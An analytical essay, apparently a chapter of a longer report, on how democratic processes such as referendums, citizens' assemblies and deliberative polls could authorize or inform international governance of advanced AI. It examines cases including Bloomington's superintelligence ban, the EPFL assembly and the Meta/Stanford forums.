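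The council approved an amended version by 7 votes to 0 on November 4, with two members absent. The ordinance would prohibit distributing or deploying superintelligence in the city, with civil penalties for violations. WBIW's *Bloomington Common Council passes ordinance banning Artificial Superintelligence* (2026) describes it as a temporary measure while state and federal law is lacking, and does not mention the 95% rule. *Bloomington mayor vetoes AI superintelligence ban, citing research, enforcement and surveillance concerns* (Askins, 2026) reports that Mayor Kerry Thomson vetoed it on November 19. The council could first try to override the veto on December 2, and would need six of its nine votes to do so.

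Thomson took the risks of AI seriously but doubted that the city had the authority to regulate superintelligence or could detect violations. In the statement published in WBIW's *Mayor Kerry Thomson declines to sign Artificial Superintelligence Ordinance 2026-29* (2026), Thomson was especially troubled that enforcement might require monitoring private digital activity. Voters can likewise approve a ban that their government has no acceptable way to enforce. In Monterey Park, California, 86% of almost 8,000 voters chose to ban data centers, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. That ban is easier to enforce because a city can usually tell whether someone is building a data center.

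The 95% rule would have let just over 5% of voters block repeal, or 1,001 people if 20,000 voted, although the council could impose the ban by an ordinary majority. If the rule meant 95% of registered voters, staying home would have had the same effect as voting to keep the ban, and repeal would have been practically impossible. The rule might also have failed in court, because an American city council generally cannot use an ordinary ordinance to stop later councils from repealing it. A treaty or a constitution could bind later voters more securely.

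The best argument for such a rule is that lifting a ban may be irreversible. A majority could be misled, or tempted by promised wealth, and if the resulting system escaped control, no later vote could correct the mistake. A decision to keep the ban can usually be reversed a year later, though people might die in the meantime of diseases that a safe superintelligence could have cured. This difference justifies making repeal harder than passing an ordinary law, but it doesn't justify a threshold anywhere near 95%. In a worldwide vote with full turnout, about 290 million people could keep a ban against the wishes of 5.5 billion, even if scientists had established that the technology was safe.

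The rules could require two majority votes at least a year apart, with an independent safety assessment published before each. This would guard against a brief panic or a well-funded campaign without letting one in twenty voters decide for everyone else. A ban could also expire after ten years unless voters renewed it before then, so that it would continue only with the consent of future voters.

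## Global citizens' assemblies

A worldwide referendum would have to reach 5.8 billion adults, most of whom would know little about the treaty they were voting on. For a citizens' assembly, organizers instead choose about a hundred people by lottery (sortition) and give them several days or weeks to hear evidence, debate it and agree on recommendations. Ancient Athens filled most of its public offices by lot, and many countries still pick juries that way. In recent years, Ireland has held assemblies on abortion and France has held one on climate policy. Two assemblies have drawn their members from the whole world. Neither was about AI, but several groups now want a global assembly on it.

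### From the lottery to the recommendations

Organizers first need a list to draw names from. Switzerland has one, and when EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI in November 2025, the Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). The world has no such register, so the organizers of a global assembly on food and climate chose locations first. *Climate and food from a global perspective* (2026) explains that an algorithm picked points on a map in September 2025, giving more weight to populous regions and slightly more to regions threatened by climate change. Local organizations looked for possible members at each point, and the organizers selected 105 of these candidates in January 2026. This is the best method available without a register, but it gives the local organizations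 a lot of influence because they decide whom to approach.

Most people who receive an invitation decline it, and those who accept tend to be better educated and more interested in politics. Organizers correct for this by weighting the lottery. Suppose half the population left school early but only a quarter of the volunteers did. To give early leavers half the seats, the lottery must give each of them three times the chance of being picked that other volunteers have. Weighting only works for traits the organizers measure, such as occupation or sex, and it cannot bring in people who would never volunteer for an assembly.

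The members then hear from experts and question them. Whoever chooses the experts can influence the result, so many assemblies have an advisory board with people from opposing sides. Facilitators run the discussions, usually in small groups, to stop confident speakers from dominating. The food assembly grouped members by time zone so that no one had to meet in the middle of the night, but this also separated Peruvians from Indonesians for much of the work.

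Language is a bigger obstacle for a global assembly than for a national one. At the first global assembly, in 2021, local hosts sat with members, handled the internet connection and interpreted for those who did not speak English. If speakers have to wait for an interpreter, a group may get through only half as much. A mistranslation could also matter a great deal when members are choosing between "pause", "ban" and "license".

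Near the end, members draft recommendations, amend them and vote. They then deliver the text to someone with the power to act on it, and many assemblies lose their influence at this stage. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention for Climate "without filter". Its 150 members made 149 proposals. Macron rejected three immediately, and the government weakened many others. In February 2021 the members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

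### Two assemblies for the whole world

The 2021 Global Assembly had 100 members from about fifty countries. They met online for 68 hours between October and December to discuss how humanity could address the climate and ecological crisis fairly and effectively. On November 1 they presented a declaration at COP26, the UN climate summit in Glasgow. Among other things, they asked states to make ecocide, the severe destruction of ecosystems, a crime. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had praised the project, but governments had not promised to respond to it. The Glasgow Climate Pact, which they adopted on November 13, does not mention the assembly.

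The food assembly's schedule ran from January 17 to March 14, 2026, with 14 three-hour online sessions. Members discussed what changes, if any, people should make to how they grow, share and eat food, so that everyone has enough while the world tackles climate change. Anyone could also organize a community assembly on the subject. The organizers, an alliance of governments, nonprofits and other groups called the Coalition for a Global Citizens' Assembly, wanted the results to "send a clear signal" to institutions at all levels, though no institution would be obliged to act on it. Food policy changes slowly, so less than nine months is too short to judge whether any government has listened.

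The European Union tried something similar on a larger scale in its 2021–2022 Conference on the Future of Europe, which included four panels of 200 people each and professional interpreters for 24 languages. Some of the final proposals required changes to the EU treaties. The European Parliament asked national governments to open a convention on treaty reform, but by 2025 they had not done so. These proposals stalled even though the EU had a parliament, a budget and a legal procedure for changing its treaties, none of which exists for the world as a whole.

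Assemblies are cheap, however. The French convention met in person on a budget of about €5.4 million, or €36,000 per member. An online assembly saves the cost of travel and hotels but has to pay interpreters and local hosts. Even at the French rate, an assembly of 105 members would cost less than €4 million, whereas a world referendum might cost $29 billion.

They are also quick. The food assembly took about six months from the drawing of the map points to its last session. On that schedule, an AI assembly that started on December 5, 2026, would finish in June 2027, more than two years before the most optimistic date for a world referendum. To do this, the organizers would need money and local partners in place at the start, and a draft for the members to judge.

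### One seat for 78 million people

Each of the assembly's 105 members stands for about 78 million of the world's 8.23 billion people, nearly the population of Germany.

A group of that size would get about one seat on average, but a simple lottery has a 35% chance of giving it none (0.99^105, since each of the 105 draws has a 99% chance of missing the group). Organizers can prevent this by reserving seats for regions, as long as they know in advance which groups need them. An AI assembly balanced by region, age, sex and education could still have nobody who works in a chip factory or has a disease that advanced AI might cure.

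Small assemblies can also misjudge majorities. If 45% of humanity would support a treaty after studying it for two months, a perfectly random assembly would still sometimes contain a majority in favor by chance.

| Members | Chance that a 1% group gets no seat | Chance that a plan with 45% support wins a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 67% | 21% |
| 105 | 35% | 15% |
| 300 | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | Almost zero | Less than 0.1% |

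Requiring two-thirds of the members, 70 out of 105, would almost eliminate false approvals of this kind. But a plan that 70% of humanity would support after studying it would then fail about one time in five. An assembly of 1,000 would be more accurate, and at the French rate it would cost €36 million, far less than a single large data center. Discussion would be harder to organize, but facilitators already split much smaller assemblies into groups. There is little reason to keep an assembly at about a hundred members if it will influence something as important as a monopoly on AI.

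Adding seats would not solve the problem of coercion. China has about 17% of the world's people and would get about 18 of the 105 seats. Organizers could hardly recruit there unless the government tolerated it, and members who criticized its AI policy might put themselves at risk. If all 18 voted no under pressure, a proposal would need the support of 61% of the remaining members to win a majority, compared with 40% if all 18 voted yes. Beijing could distort a world referendum more by reporting false returns, because a government that counts its own votes can also inflate turnout, whereas a lottery fixes China's share of the seats.

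### Forty people on AI in Switzerland

The EPFL assembly had 40 members for the roughly two million inhabitants of French-speaking Switzerland, or one for about every 50,000 people. The EPFL AI Center reports that 734 of the 7,000 people who received letters answered a questionnaire. Of these, 177 said they were willing and able to attend for four days, about 2.5% of those invited. The figures below show how the group changed at each stage.

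| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Place themselves on the political right (8–10 on a scale of 0–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |

The volunteers were more educated than typical citizens, but the weighted lottery overcorrected for this, so the members were less educated than typical citizens. The lottery only partly corrected the volunteers' political skew, and the members voted in Swiss referendums unusually regularly.

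The participants met on two weekends. On the first day they agreed on rules for discussion, heard an introduction to AI from Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, and questioned two members of the national parliament. On the second day they heard more experts and identified eight groups of issues. On the third day they reduced these to five and set objectives for each. They spent the last day writing proposals, which they debated and voted on together while an editor changed the text on a large screen.

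The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent audit body and a task force against cybercrime. The members also wanted limits on autonomous decisions by AI systems, and summed up their view as "AI, good servant, bad master". One proposal asked for lasting public funding for AI research at institutions including EPFL, which had organized the assembly and supplied its main expert. On average, members also left with a more favorable view of AI than they arrived with. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, so they did not feel manipulated, and they may have had good reasons to want more public research. But a world assembly whose main expert came from an AI company, or from MIRI, would need to guard against that expert swaying the members' proposals.

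None of this amounts to approval of a world project, because nobody asked the members whether one international body should build advanced AI or whether training should stop at 10^24 FLOP. They chose their own issues and almost always addressed Swiss institutions, with passing references to international research and copyright law. Their neighbors' answers to the questionnaire give some reason to doubt that they would have favored such a body. Although 63% were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, only 7% gave international organizations the main responsibility for governing it, while 31% gave it to the Swiss government and 27% did not know. The question did not describe any particular treaty, and only about a tenth of the people invited replied, so a concrete proposal might get more support.

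### Designs for a world assembly on AI

Connected by Data, a British nonprofit that promotes public involvement in decisions about data and AI, compared five designs in *Global Citizen Deliberation on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). An independent global assembly could deal with AI as a whole. A panel of citizens could review scientific reports and the outcomes of AI summits. Organizers could hold linked discussions in many countries, use software to collect and combine many people's views, or persuade assemblies on other subjects to take up AI too.

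The review panel is the most promising of these for authorization, because it would respond to a document that somebody had to defend. If governments drafted a treaty for MAGIC, for example, a panel could ask who would appoint MAGIC's director and what would happen if a member state seized the facility. An independent assembly would have more freedom, but it might spend its time on copyright and schools, as the Swiss members did, and never discuss who may train advanced AI.

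Connected by Data has since helped develop a plan to connect public deliberation to the UN. With the University of Sheffield, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the ISWE Foundation, it published the white paper *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* on July 6, 2026, the day the Global Dialogue opened in Geneva. According to the University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026), the track would combine top-down deliberation through international institutions with bottom-up community assemblies. A "docking point" would carry information between them, so that the UN would answer communities as well as listen to them. By September, the campaign's supporters had sent recommendations for the next Dialogue and were designing a toolkit for community assemblies, according to its website, Citizens' Track on AI.

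The white paper's supporters have also compiled a case book of more than 80 public processes on AI over five years, with over 200,000 participants from more than 95 countries. This record shows that organizers know how to run such events. The totals don't measure worldwide support for anything, since the participants answered different questions and make up about 0.002% of humanity. A citizens' track would also have the same limits as the Dialogue, which does not make decisions. It could make governments explain themselves to more people, but it could not give a new AI body more authority than the Dialogue has.

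The Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore has made the most ambitious proposals. In January 2024 she urged the World Economic Forum to support a permanent global assembly on climate and AI. Campaigners hoped to launch it at a UN summit that September, but the pact governments adopted there did not create one. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), Landemore still considers a multi-year process ending in a global assembly the best option, but she doubts there is time for it and suggests working at three speeds.

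The first and fastest stage would use AI platforms that already reach hundreds of millions of people. Within months, chatbots would ask users what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft "constitution". Next, people would discuss the draft online, helped by AI facilitators. Finally, local and national assemblies, with referendums where possible, would feed into a global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could approve, amend or replace the earlier versions. If there were no time for the later stages, the first draft would still be available.

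Landemore gives some evidence that the first stage is practical. In 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But the sample included only people who already used its product, and the companies running the consultation would have an interest in the answers. Landemore also cites an investigation by *The Economist*, which compared 25 AI models with surveys from 88 countries. The models' answers often expressed more extreme values than the average respondent's, and in some cases were more secular or individualist than those of any society. A model summarizing humanity's opinions might therefore skew them toward its own. Landemore suggests having several models debate the draft and record their disagreements, and leaving the final text to human deliberation.

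The resulting constitution would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which governments and campaigners still invoke. However, governments had already approved the Declaration through the UN General Assembly in 1948, and the two main treaties that made its principles binding still did not enter into force until 1976. An AI constitution that took 28 years to become binding would be far too late for a decision about superintelligence. States that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research or to preferential supplies of chips. But only states and companies that controlled chips and research could impose these penalties, so the assembly's influence would depend on their cooperation.

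One objection to consulting AI users is that many people would be left out. Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women, and that later generations corrected this without declaring those constitutions void. This is a good argument for starting with an imperfect process, but it does not show that the excluded women had authorized the early constitutions. Later correction is also possible only if the decision can still be changed. People who gain the vote can change an earlier decision about schools, but they may have no way to reverse a decision to build superintelligence.

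### An assembly to set the pace

In September 2026 Landemore went further in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador (Landemore and Tang, 2026). On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress at the frontier of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had agreed within hours. Both promised outside evaluators ongoing access to their systems. Landemore and Tang argue that the race will continue anyway, because each company and government fears that the others will not slow down. They propose a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

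Their argument rests on a game called the stag hunt. Hunters can catch a stag if they all cooperate, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone, and then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag and would settle for a hare only after losing confidence in the others. In the AI race, the stag is a slowdown long enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

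Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6, and slowing down while a competitor races is worth nothing. The company should slow down only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all its competitors will too. With six competitors acting independently, each would have to be about 92% likely to slow down (0.92^6 ≈ 0.6). Small doubts about each competitor can therefore keep every company racing.

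Landemore and Tang conclude that the players need assurance more than coercion, and that frontier AI need not come under a single world power. Assurance requires verification and a witness whom every side believes. Evaluators hired by the companies and applying the companies' own risk thresholds cannot reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government.

This is a real alternative to centralized AI governance if each party values a shared slowdown more than winning the race. But a company or government that thinks the danger is small, and that the first superintelligence would give it lasting dominance, might value winning at 15 and a shared slowdown at only 10. It would race even if it were certain that everyone else would slow down, and no witness could change its mind. Companies and governments disagree widely about the size of the risk, so some may be in a stag hunt while others are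 not. A single determined defector would spoil the slowdown, and stopping that defector would take the kind of enforcement in MIRI's draft.

An assembly might also struggle to be a credible witness. Its members could not inspect a data center themselves, so they would depend on technical evaluators, and a government that distrusted the evaluators would have little reason to trust the assembly's account of their findings. If seats were allocated by population, an assembly of 105 would have about 18 members from China and four from the United States, which the US government might not regard as neutral. Giving the two countries equal numbers of seats would help, but would make the assembly less representative of humanity.

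Independence from governments helps a citizens' assembly give impartial testimony, but it is a disadvantage if the assembly is meant to set limits, because companies follow rules made under national law. If an assembly with no mandate from any state recommended a pace of development, Anthropic or OpenAI could promise to follow it, but a competitor that made no such promise would be free to go faster.

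### Can unelected people decide for the rest?

The most basic disagreement about these assemblies is whether being chosen by lot gives members the authority to decide for everyone else. In *Open Democracy* (2020), Landemore argues that people chosen by lot can represent others democratically because everyone has the same chance of being selected, whereas elections favor candidates who are ambitious, well connected and good at campaigning. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that giving such assemblies the power to decide would require everyone else to defer blindly to their decisions.

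Lafont argues that the deliberation that makes an assembly's opinion valuable also makes it differ from the public's. Suppose a farmer in Kenya opposes giving one international body a monopoly on AI. At the start, her view is about as common in the assembly as it is in the world. After two months of evidence, 70 of the 105 members support the monopoly. The farmer has not heard the evidence and still opposes it. She knows that many people who began with her opinion changed their minds, but she can't tell whether she would have joined them or the 35 who voted no. If she must accept the decision simply because the assembly reached it, she has given up her judgment to people she has no control over.

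Referendums held after assemblies show that this gap can be large. In 2004 a citizens' assembly in the Canadian province of British Columbia voted 146 to 7 for a new electoral system. The system won 58% of the vote in a 2005 referendum, short of the 60% it needed, and 39% in a second referendum in 2009. In Ireland, 64% of assembly members voted in 2017 to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, and 66% of voters removed the constitutional ban the following year. But in 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments, one on the family and one on care, by 68% and 74%, after another assembly had recommended changes in both areas. The government had altered the assembly's wording, which may explain part of the defeat.

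Landemore answers that voters already defer to elected legislators on almost everything, and few of them read the bills. She also argues that deference to an assembly need not be blind, since the assembly can broadcast its hearings, publish its reasons, take suggestions from outsiders and put its conclusions to a referendum. In *Open Democracy*, she distinguishes representing people democratically from having legitimate authority over them. Legitimate authority requires that a majority has at some point approved the arrangement, so a lottery alone is not sufficient.

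The comparison with legislators only partly works. Voters can remove a legislator, and parties announce in advance roughly what they will do. Assembly members go home when their work is finished, so nobody can punish them for a bad decision. A referendum answers Lafont's objection better, but then the voters would authorize the arrangement and the assembly would advise them, as in Ireland.

Landemore's distinction between representation and authority also holds for AI governance. A jury can send someone to prison because the law gives it that power. If twelve people chosen at random on the street heard the same evidence with the same care, their verdict would bind nobody. Giving everyone an equal chance of selection would not supply the legal authority that a global assembly on AI lacks. In a lottery for 105 seats, each adult on Earth would have about a 1 in 55 million chance of selection,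 which could hardly count as consent from those who were not selected.

An unelected assembly can therefore authorize something on everyone's behalf, but only if those entitled to decide have delegated the decision to it beforehand. A global assembly would need a treaty or a referendum to give it that authority, and either would cause delays. Without that authority, its recommendations are evidence of what people might think after careful study. This evidence could help a parliament decide whether to ratify MIRI's treaty, since legislators otherwise hear mostly from lobbyists, experts and their most active constituents.

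*AI and Democratic Publics* criticizes the emphasis on sortition and deliberation on different grounds, arguing that researchers should study enduring publics and how they shape collective behavior. If MAGIC broke its promises five years after a temporary assembly had endorsed it, the assembly's members would have scattered, and unions, parties and campaign groups would have to organize the opposition.

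### Which decisions to hand over

A treaty could give an assembly some powers without letting it run an AI project. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (August 2026) argues that assemblies are well suited to deciding which values a society wants to pursue and how much risk it will accept for them, but badly suited to diagnosing a technical incident, which takes speed, expertise and sometimes information too dangerous to share. It argues that officials should act in an emergency, within limits that an assembly helped to set in advance, and that an assembly could later review whether they stayed within those limits.

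Under MIRI's treaty, for example, an assembly could decide in advance how strong the evidence of a secret project must be before states use force. Under Intelsat for AGI, it could have a say in the values that developers train into the system, which the proposal leaves to member governments. The assembly would have more power if the project needed its agreement to release a model, but this would also be more dangerous if the assembly worked slowly while a competitor was catching up.

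Reviewing officials' conduct would be hardest at a body as secretive as MAGIC. Giving 105 randomly chosen people access to its research would increase the risk of leaks, but they would learn little from a summary written by MAGIC's own staff. Inspectors with full access could report to the assembly and answer its questions in private. The members would then have to trust the inspectors rather than the people under review.

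### Local assemblies

Stefaan Verhulst, a data governance researcher, and Claudia Chwalisz, the founder of a nonprofit that promotes citizens' assemblies, oppose the focus on a global assembly. In *The Case for Local and Regional Public Engagement in Governing Artificial Intelligence*, written before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, they argue that deliberation is usually most meaningful, and most likely to lead to action, at local and regional levels. Members of a local assembly know the schools, hospitals and employers they are discussing, and can meet in person in their own language. They can also present their recommendations to a council that can adopt them.

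The case for local assemblies is convincing for most uses of AI. People in Nairobi and Lausanne may want different rules for AI in the classroom, and a global body doesn't need to choose between them. The case is weaker for training advanced AI, because a system built in Texas could harm people in both cities. A local assembly can ask its government to support a limit on training, but it can't set one for the rest of the world.

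National assemblies could be a better compromise than either. Once governments had a draft treaty, each willing country could convene an assembly of, say, 150 people to examine it before the legislature voted. A hundred countries would have 15,000 members in total. New Zealand would have 150, whereas it could expect less than a tenth of a seat in a global assembly of 105. Each assembly would advise a parliament that could refuse to ratify the treaty. At the French rate, the hundred assemblies would cost about €540 million. They could meet at the same time, so they would add months rather than years to the process.

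Members of different national assemblies would not hear one another's arguments, however, and an American assembly might never have to explain to anyone in Bangladesh why Americans should hold most of the votes. Before the national assemblies met, a global assembly could bring together people from countries that would run the project and countries that would only be subject to it. It could send its objections to the negotiators while they could still change the text, and the national assemblies could then check whether the negotiators had answered them.

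## Deliberative polls

In a deliberative poll, organizers survey hundreds or thousands of people, give them a weekend to study and discuss a subject, and then survey them again. This avoids two problems with a citizens' assembly of 105 people, which is small enough to misjudge what the majority thinks and whose members must agree on a joint text. The political scientist James Fishkin devised the method in 1988 and now directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab. According to the lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?*, organizers have used it more than 150 times in over 50 countries and jurisdictions.

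### From the first questionnaire to the second

The organizers of a deliberative poll first survey a random sample of the population, then invite members of the sample to a weekend of discussion, in person or online. Meta, which has commissioned several of these polls, provides internet access and childcare to participants who need them. Without such help, poor people and parents of young children would be more likely to drop out.

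Participants receive a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, which an advisory committee has checked for balance. They discuss the proposals in small groups (eight to ten people in Meta's forums) and agree on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Trained moderators traditionally ran the groups, but in recent online polls Stanford's software has managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil.

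At the end, each participant answers the original questions again. Fishkin and Luskin's *The Academic debate* describes a European poll that also gave participants a questionnaire on arrival, which can help separate the effect of preparing at home from the effect of the event.

A control group of similar people answers the questionnaires without attending. If a chatbot scandal broke during the weekend, it would probably change opinions in both groups, so organizers subtract the control group's change from the participants' change. In Brazil in 2023, for example, participants' average rating of a proposal to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell from 5.08 to 4.02 on a scale of 0 to 10. The control group's average rose by about 0.09, so the estimated effect of the forum was a fall of about 1.15.

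### Informed opinion

An ordinary poll measures what people think now, even if they have never considered the subject before. Stanford says the changes in a deliberative poll represent "the conclusions the public would reach" if people had the opportunity to become more informed and engaged. Those conclusions can differ a lot from people's initial opinions. In a 2011 poll in South Korea, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34% after deliberation.

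The results of a deliberative poll show how many participants hold each view, because participants don't have to compromise on a recommendation as they would in an assembly. But they can only rate the options in the questionnaire. If they disliked MAGIC, they couldn't suggest a different institution, as an assembly could.

A deliberative poll can ask about many proposals separately. Meta's forums have covered as many as 56, so participants in a poll on AI could support a training limit, reject military strikes and object to the United States holding a majority of votes. A referendum would combine these judgments into a single yes or no.

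### The forums on AI

Companies have paid for most of the large deliberative polls on AI. The table also includes Meta's 2022 forum on virtual reality, which had the widest reach.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 32 | Over 6,300 | Bullying and harassment in virtual reality |
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | Principles for chatbots |
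| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | Personalized and human-like AI agents |
| October 2025 | United States | 254 | Rules for AI that makes decisions about people |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | Uses and safeguards for AI agents |
| November 2025 | India, United States | 550 | AI glasses and other wearables |

The 2022 forum is good evidence that organizers can run a deliberative poll in dozens of countries at once. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Results of First Global Deliberative Poll®* reports that 14 research partners recruited the participants, who deliberated in 23 languages. Participants' scores on factual questions rose by about ten percentage points. But the sample represented social media users rather than all adults, and it left out China.

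Each country had about 200 participants on average. For a simple random sample of that size, the margin of error is about seven points, so a country's result could be 55% in favor even if a majority of its population were against. A poll meant to inform national parliaments would need larger samples in each country than one that reported only a worldwide total.

The next table gives some examples of how opinions changed.

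| Proposal | Sample | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform owners should have access to video from private virtual spaces | 32 countries, 2022 | 59% | 71% |
| Platforms should remove private spaces with repeated bullying | 32 countries, 2022 | 39% | 43% |
| Chatbots should use past conversations even if the user is not informed | United States, 2023 | 44% | 34% |
| Governments should decide how people use AI glasses in public | United States, 2025 | 32% | 39% |
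| There should be no rules on using AI glasses in public | United States, 2025 | 36% | 24% |

These shifts are moderate, and the forums did not cause all of them. In *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024) compared participants with the control groups on 36 measures in each of the four countries. They found statistically significant effects in 30 of the 144 comparisons: 11 in Spain, eight in Germany, seven in Brazil and four in the United States. Chance alone would produce about seven. Chang and colleagues argue that unchanged opinions matter too, because participants kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

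Some apparent gains in support also come from people who previously had no opinion. On government rules for AI glasses, support rose by seven points and the share who didn't know or didn't answer fell by seven, while opposition fell by only two. The average rating rose only slightly, from 4.05 to 4.25 out of 10.

The samples are less random than the method's description suggests. In 2023, the polling company YouGov interviewed about 16,300 people who had signed up for survey panels, and 9.4% of them took part in the forum. As with citizens' assemblies, weighting can only partly correct for this self-selection. Before the German event began, the participants differed significantly from the control group on at least eleven proposals.

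Six companies (Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft) took part in the November 2025 forum on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants favored agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones, though less so if users had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that people in both countries wanted agents to ask about their culture rather than infer it from their location or language. Neither summary gives before-and-after figures.

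Stanford's own American poll in October 2025 came closer to lawmaking, because participants considered proposals from a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions in areas such as work, health care and housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part.

No deliberative poll on international control of AI appears to have taken place. The technology polls listed in the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Understanding AI Adoption* cover company products, schools, internet governance and the reliability of information in Taiwan. None is about who may train the most advanced systems. These polls show that a poll on international control is practical, but they give almost no evidence of how it would turn out.

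### Online dialogues

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, runs a faster kind of consultation called Global Dialogues. The nonprofit's *Democracy and AI* reports six rounds in 2025, with more than 10,000 participants from over 70 countries. The organizers recruit people from different groups in set proportions and use AI to translate and guide the exchange. In a typical online dialogue of this kind, participants write short answers to open questions and then vote on each other's answers.

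Software then groups the responses and looks for "bridging" statements, which win support from people who usually disagree. Suppose a poll has equal numbers of young and older participants. One statement is supported by 95% of the young and 45% of the older participants, and another by 66% and 64%. The first has more support overall (70% to 65%), but a bridging method that ranks statements by their support in the least favorable group would choose the second. Bridging is useful for finding terms that many countries might accept, but it can favor vague statements. Almost everyone might agree that AI should be safe, including people who would vote against both MAGIC and a ban.

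Faster formats allow less discussion. Participants see one another's opinions, but they don't spend a weekend in the same small group or question a panel of rival experts. There is also usually no control group to show whether the exchange changed anyone's mind.

Samples in each country are also small. The ninth round of the Collective Intelligence Project's survey had 1,103 participants from 69 countries, an average of 16 per country. The project says the survey is not a nationally representative opinion poll. In that round, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. Negotiators could use such a dialogue to find objections to a draft within weeks and then test the revised draft in a deliberative poll.

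### From informed opinion to authorization

Supporters of a centralized project might argue from a favorable poll as follows:

1. A deliberative poll shows what people would think of a proposal if they were informed.
2. Most participants approve of the project after deliberating.
3. If most people would approve of a project once informed, it has their approval.
4. The project therefore has the approval of most people.

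The third premise is false if "approval" means authorization, because authorization is an act. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who has refused, even if the patient would probably agree after reading the medical literature. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued similarly in *The Original Position* (1973) that an agreement a person would have made does not bind them as a real one does. Someone who would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before learning its value, has no duty to sell it at that price on Wednesday.

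The danger in an emergency might justify temporary action, but a poll couldn't give that action public authorization. A defender of the argument could compare humanity, when there is no time to ask everyone, to an unconscious patient whom doctors may treat on the assumption that she would agree. But parliaments can vote within months, and some citizens have already made up their minds.

In *Democracy and Deliberation* (1991), Fishkin described the results of a deliberative poll as prescriptive, with a "recommending force" for decision-makers. Since 2017, Mongolian law has required a deliberative poll before parliament considers constitutional amendments. Mongolia held one with almost 700 citizens in April 2017, and parliament amended the constitution in 2019. The poll was advisory, and the amendments got their legal authority from parliament's vote.

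Informed opinion could support an AI treaty in the same way. If the Dutch parliament ratified MIRI's draft and a deliberative poll found that 65% of informed Dutch citizens favored it, critics would find it harder to claim that the parliament had relied on public ignorance. If support fell from 65% to 40% over the weekend of deliberation, legislators would have good reason to hesitate, even if ordinary polls favored the treaty.

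### The briefing and the sponsor

A deliberative poll needs a good briefing even if its results are only advisory. A briefing on MIRI's proposed ban would have to cover the probability that superintelligence would kill everyone, and specialists' estimates of that vary enormously. Participants told that the risk is 1% might reach a different conclusion from those told it is 50%. The committee could print the whole range, but it would still have to decide whose estimates to include.

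Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard University event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but without the other safeguards of a deliberative poll. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session. Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, co-wrote the book. The participants had chosen to attend, so a change in their opinions would be weak evidence of what the general public would conclude from a balanced briefing.

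Fishkin responds to worries about bias by pointing to the vetting committee, the panels of opposing experts, and a briefing that anyone can inspect. Participants also rate the event. In the 2022 forum, more than 80% thought that the issue guide and the experts' presentation of different views were balanced.

These ratings help to rule out crude propaganda, but participants are unlikely to notice that an argument was left out if they have never heard it. Some participants also see bias in the process. At the American wearables forum, 20% agreed that the discussion platform sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026).

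To test the briefing, organizers could have supporters and opponents of a treaty each write a version they consider fair, then randomly assign each participant to one of the two. With 800 people in each group, chance would rarely produce a gap in support of more than about five percentage points. A larger gap would suggest that the result depended on who wrote the briefing.

Sponsors can influence the result before deliberation begins, by choosing the questions. In 2023 Meta selected the four countries, and the agenda covered how chatbots should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones. Meta says its 2022 forum helped persuade it to offer a tool that detects abusive speech in virtual worlds, but the company was free to ignore the participants.

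The forums also tended to leave people more favorable to AI. The share who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose in all ten national samples between 2023 and 2025, by from one point in South Africa to twelve in Turkey. MediaPost's *Stanford, Meta Find Chatbots Are Ready For People* took the 2023 results as a sign that the industry could benefit from advertising that teaches consumers about the technology.

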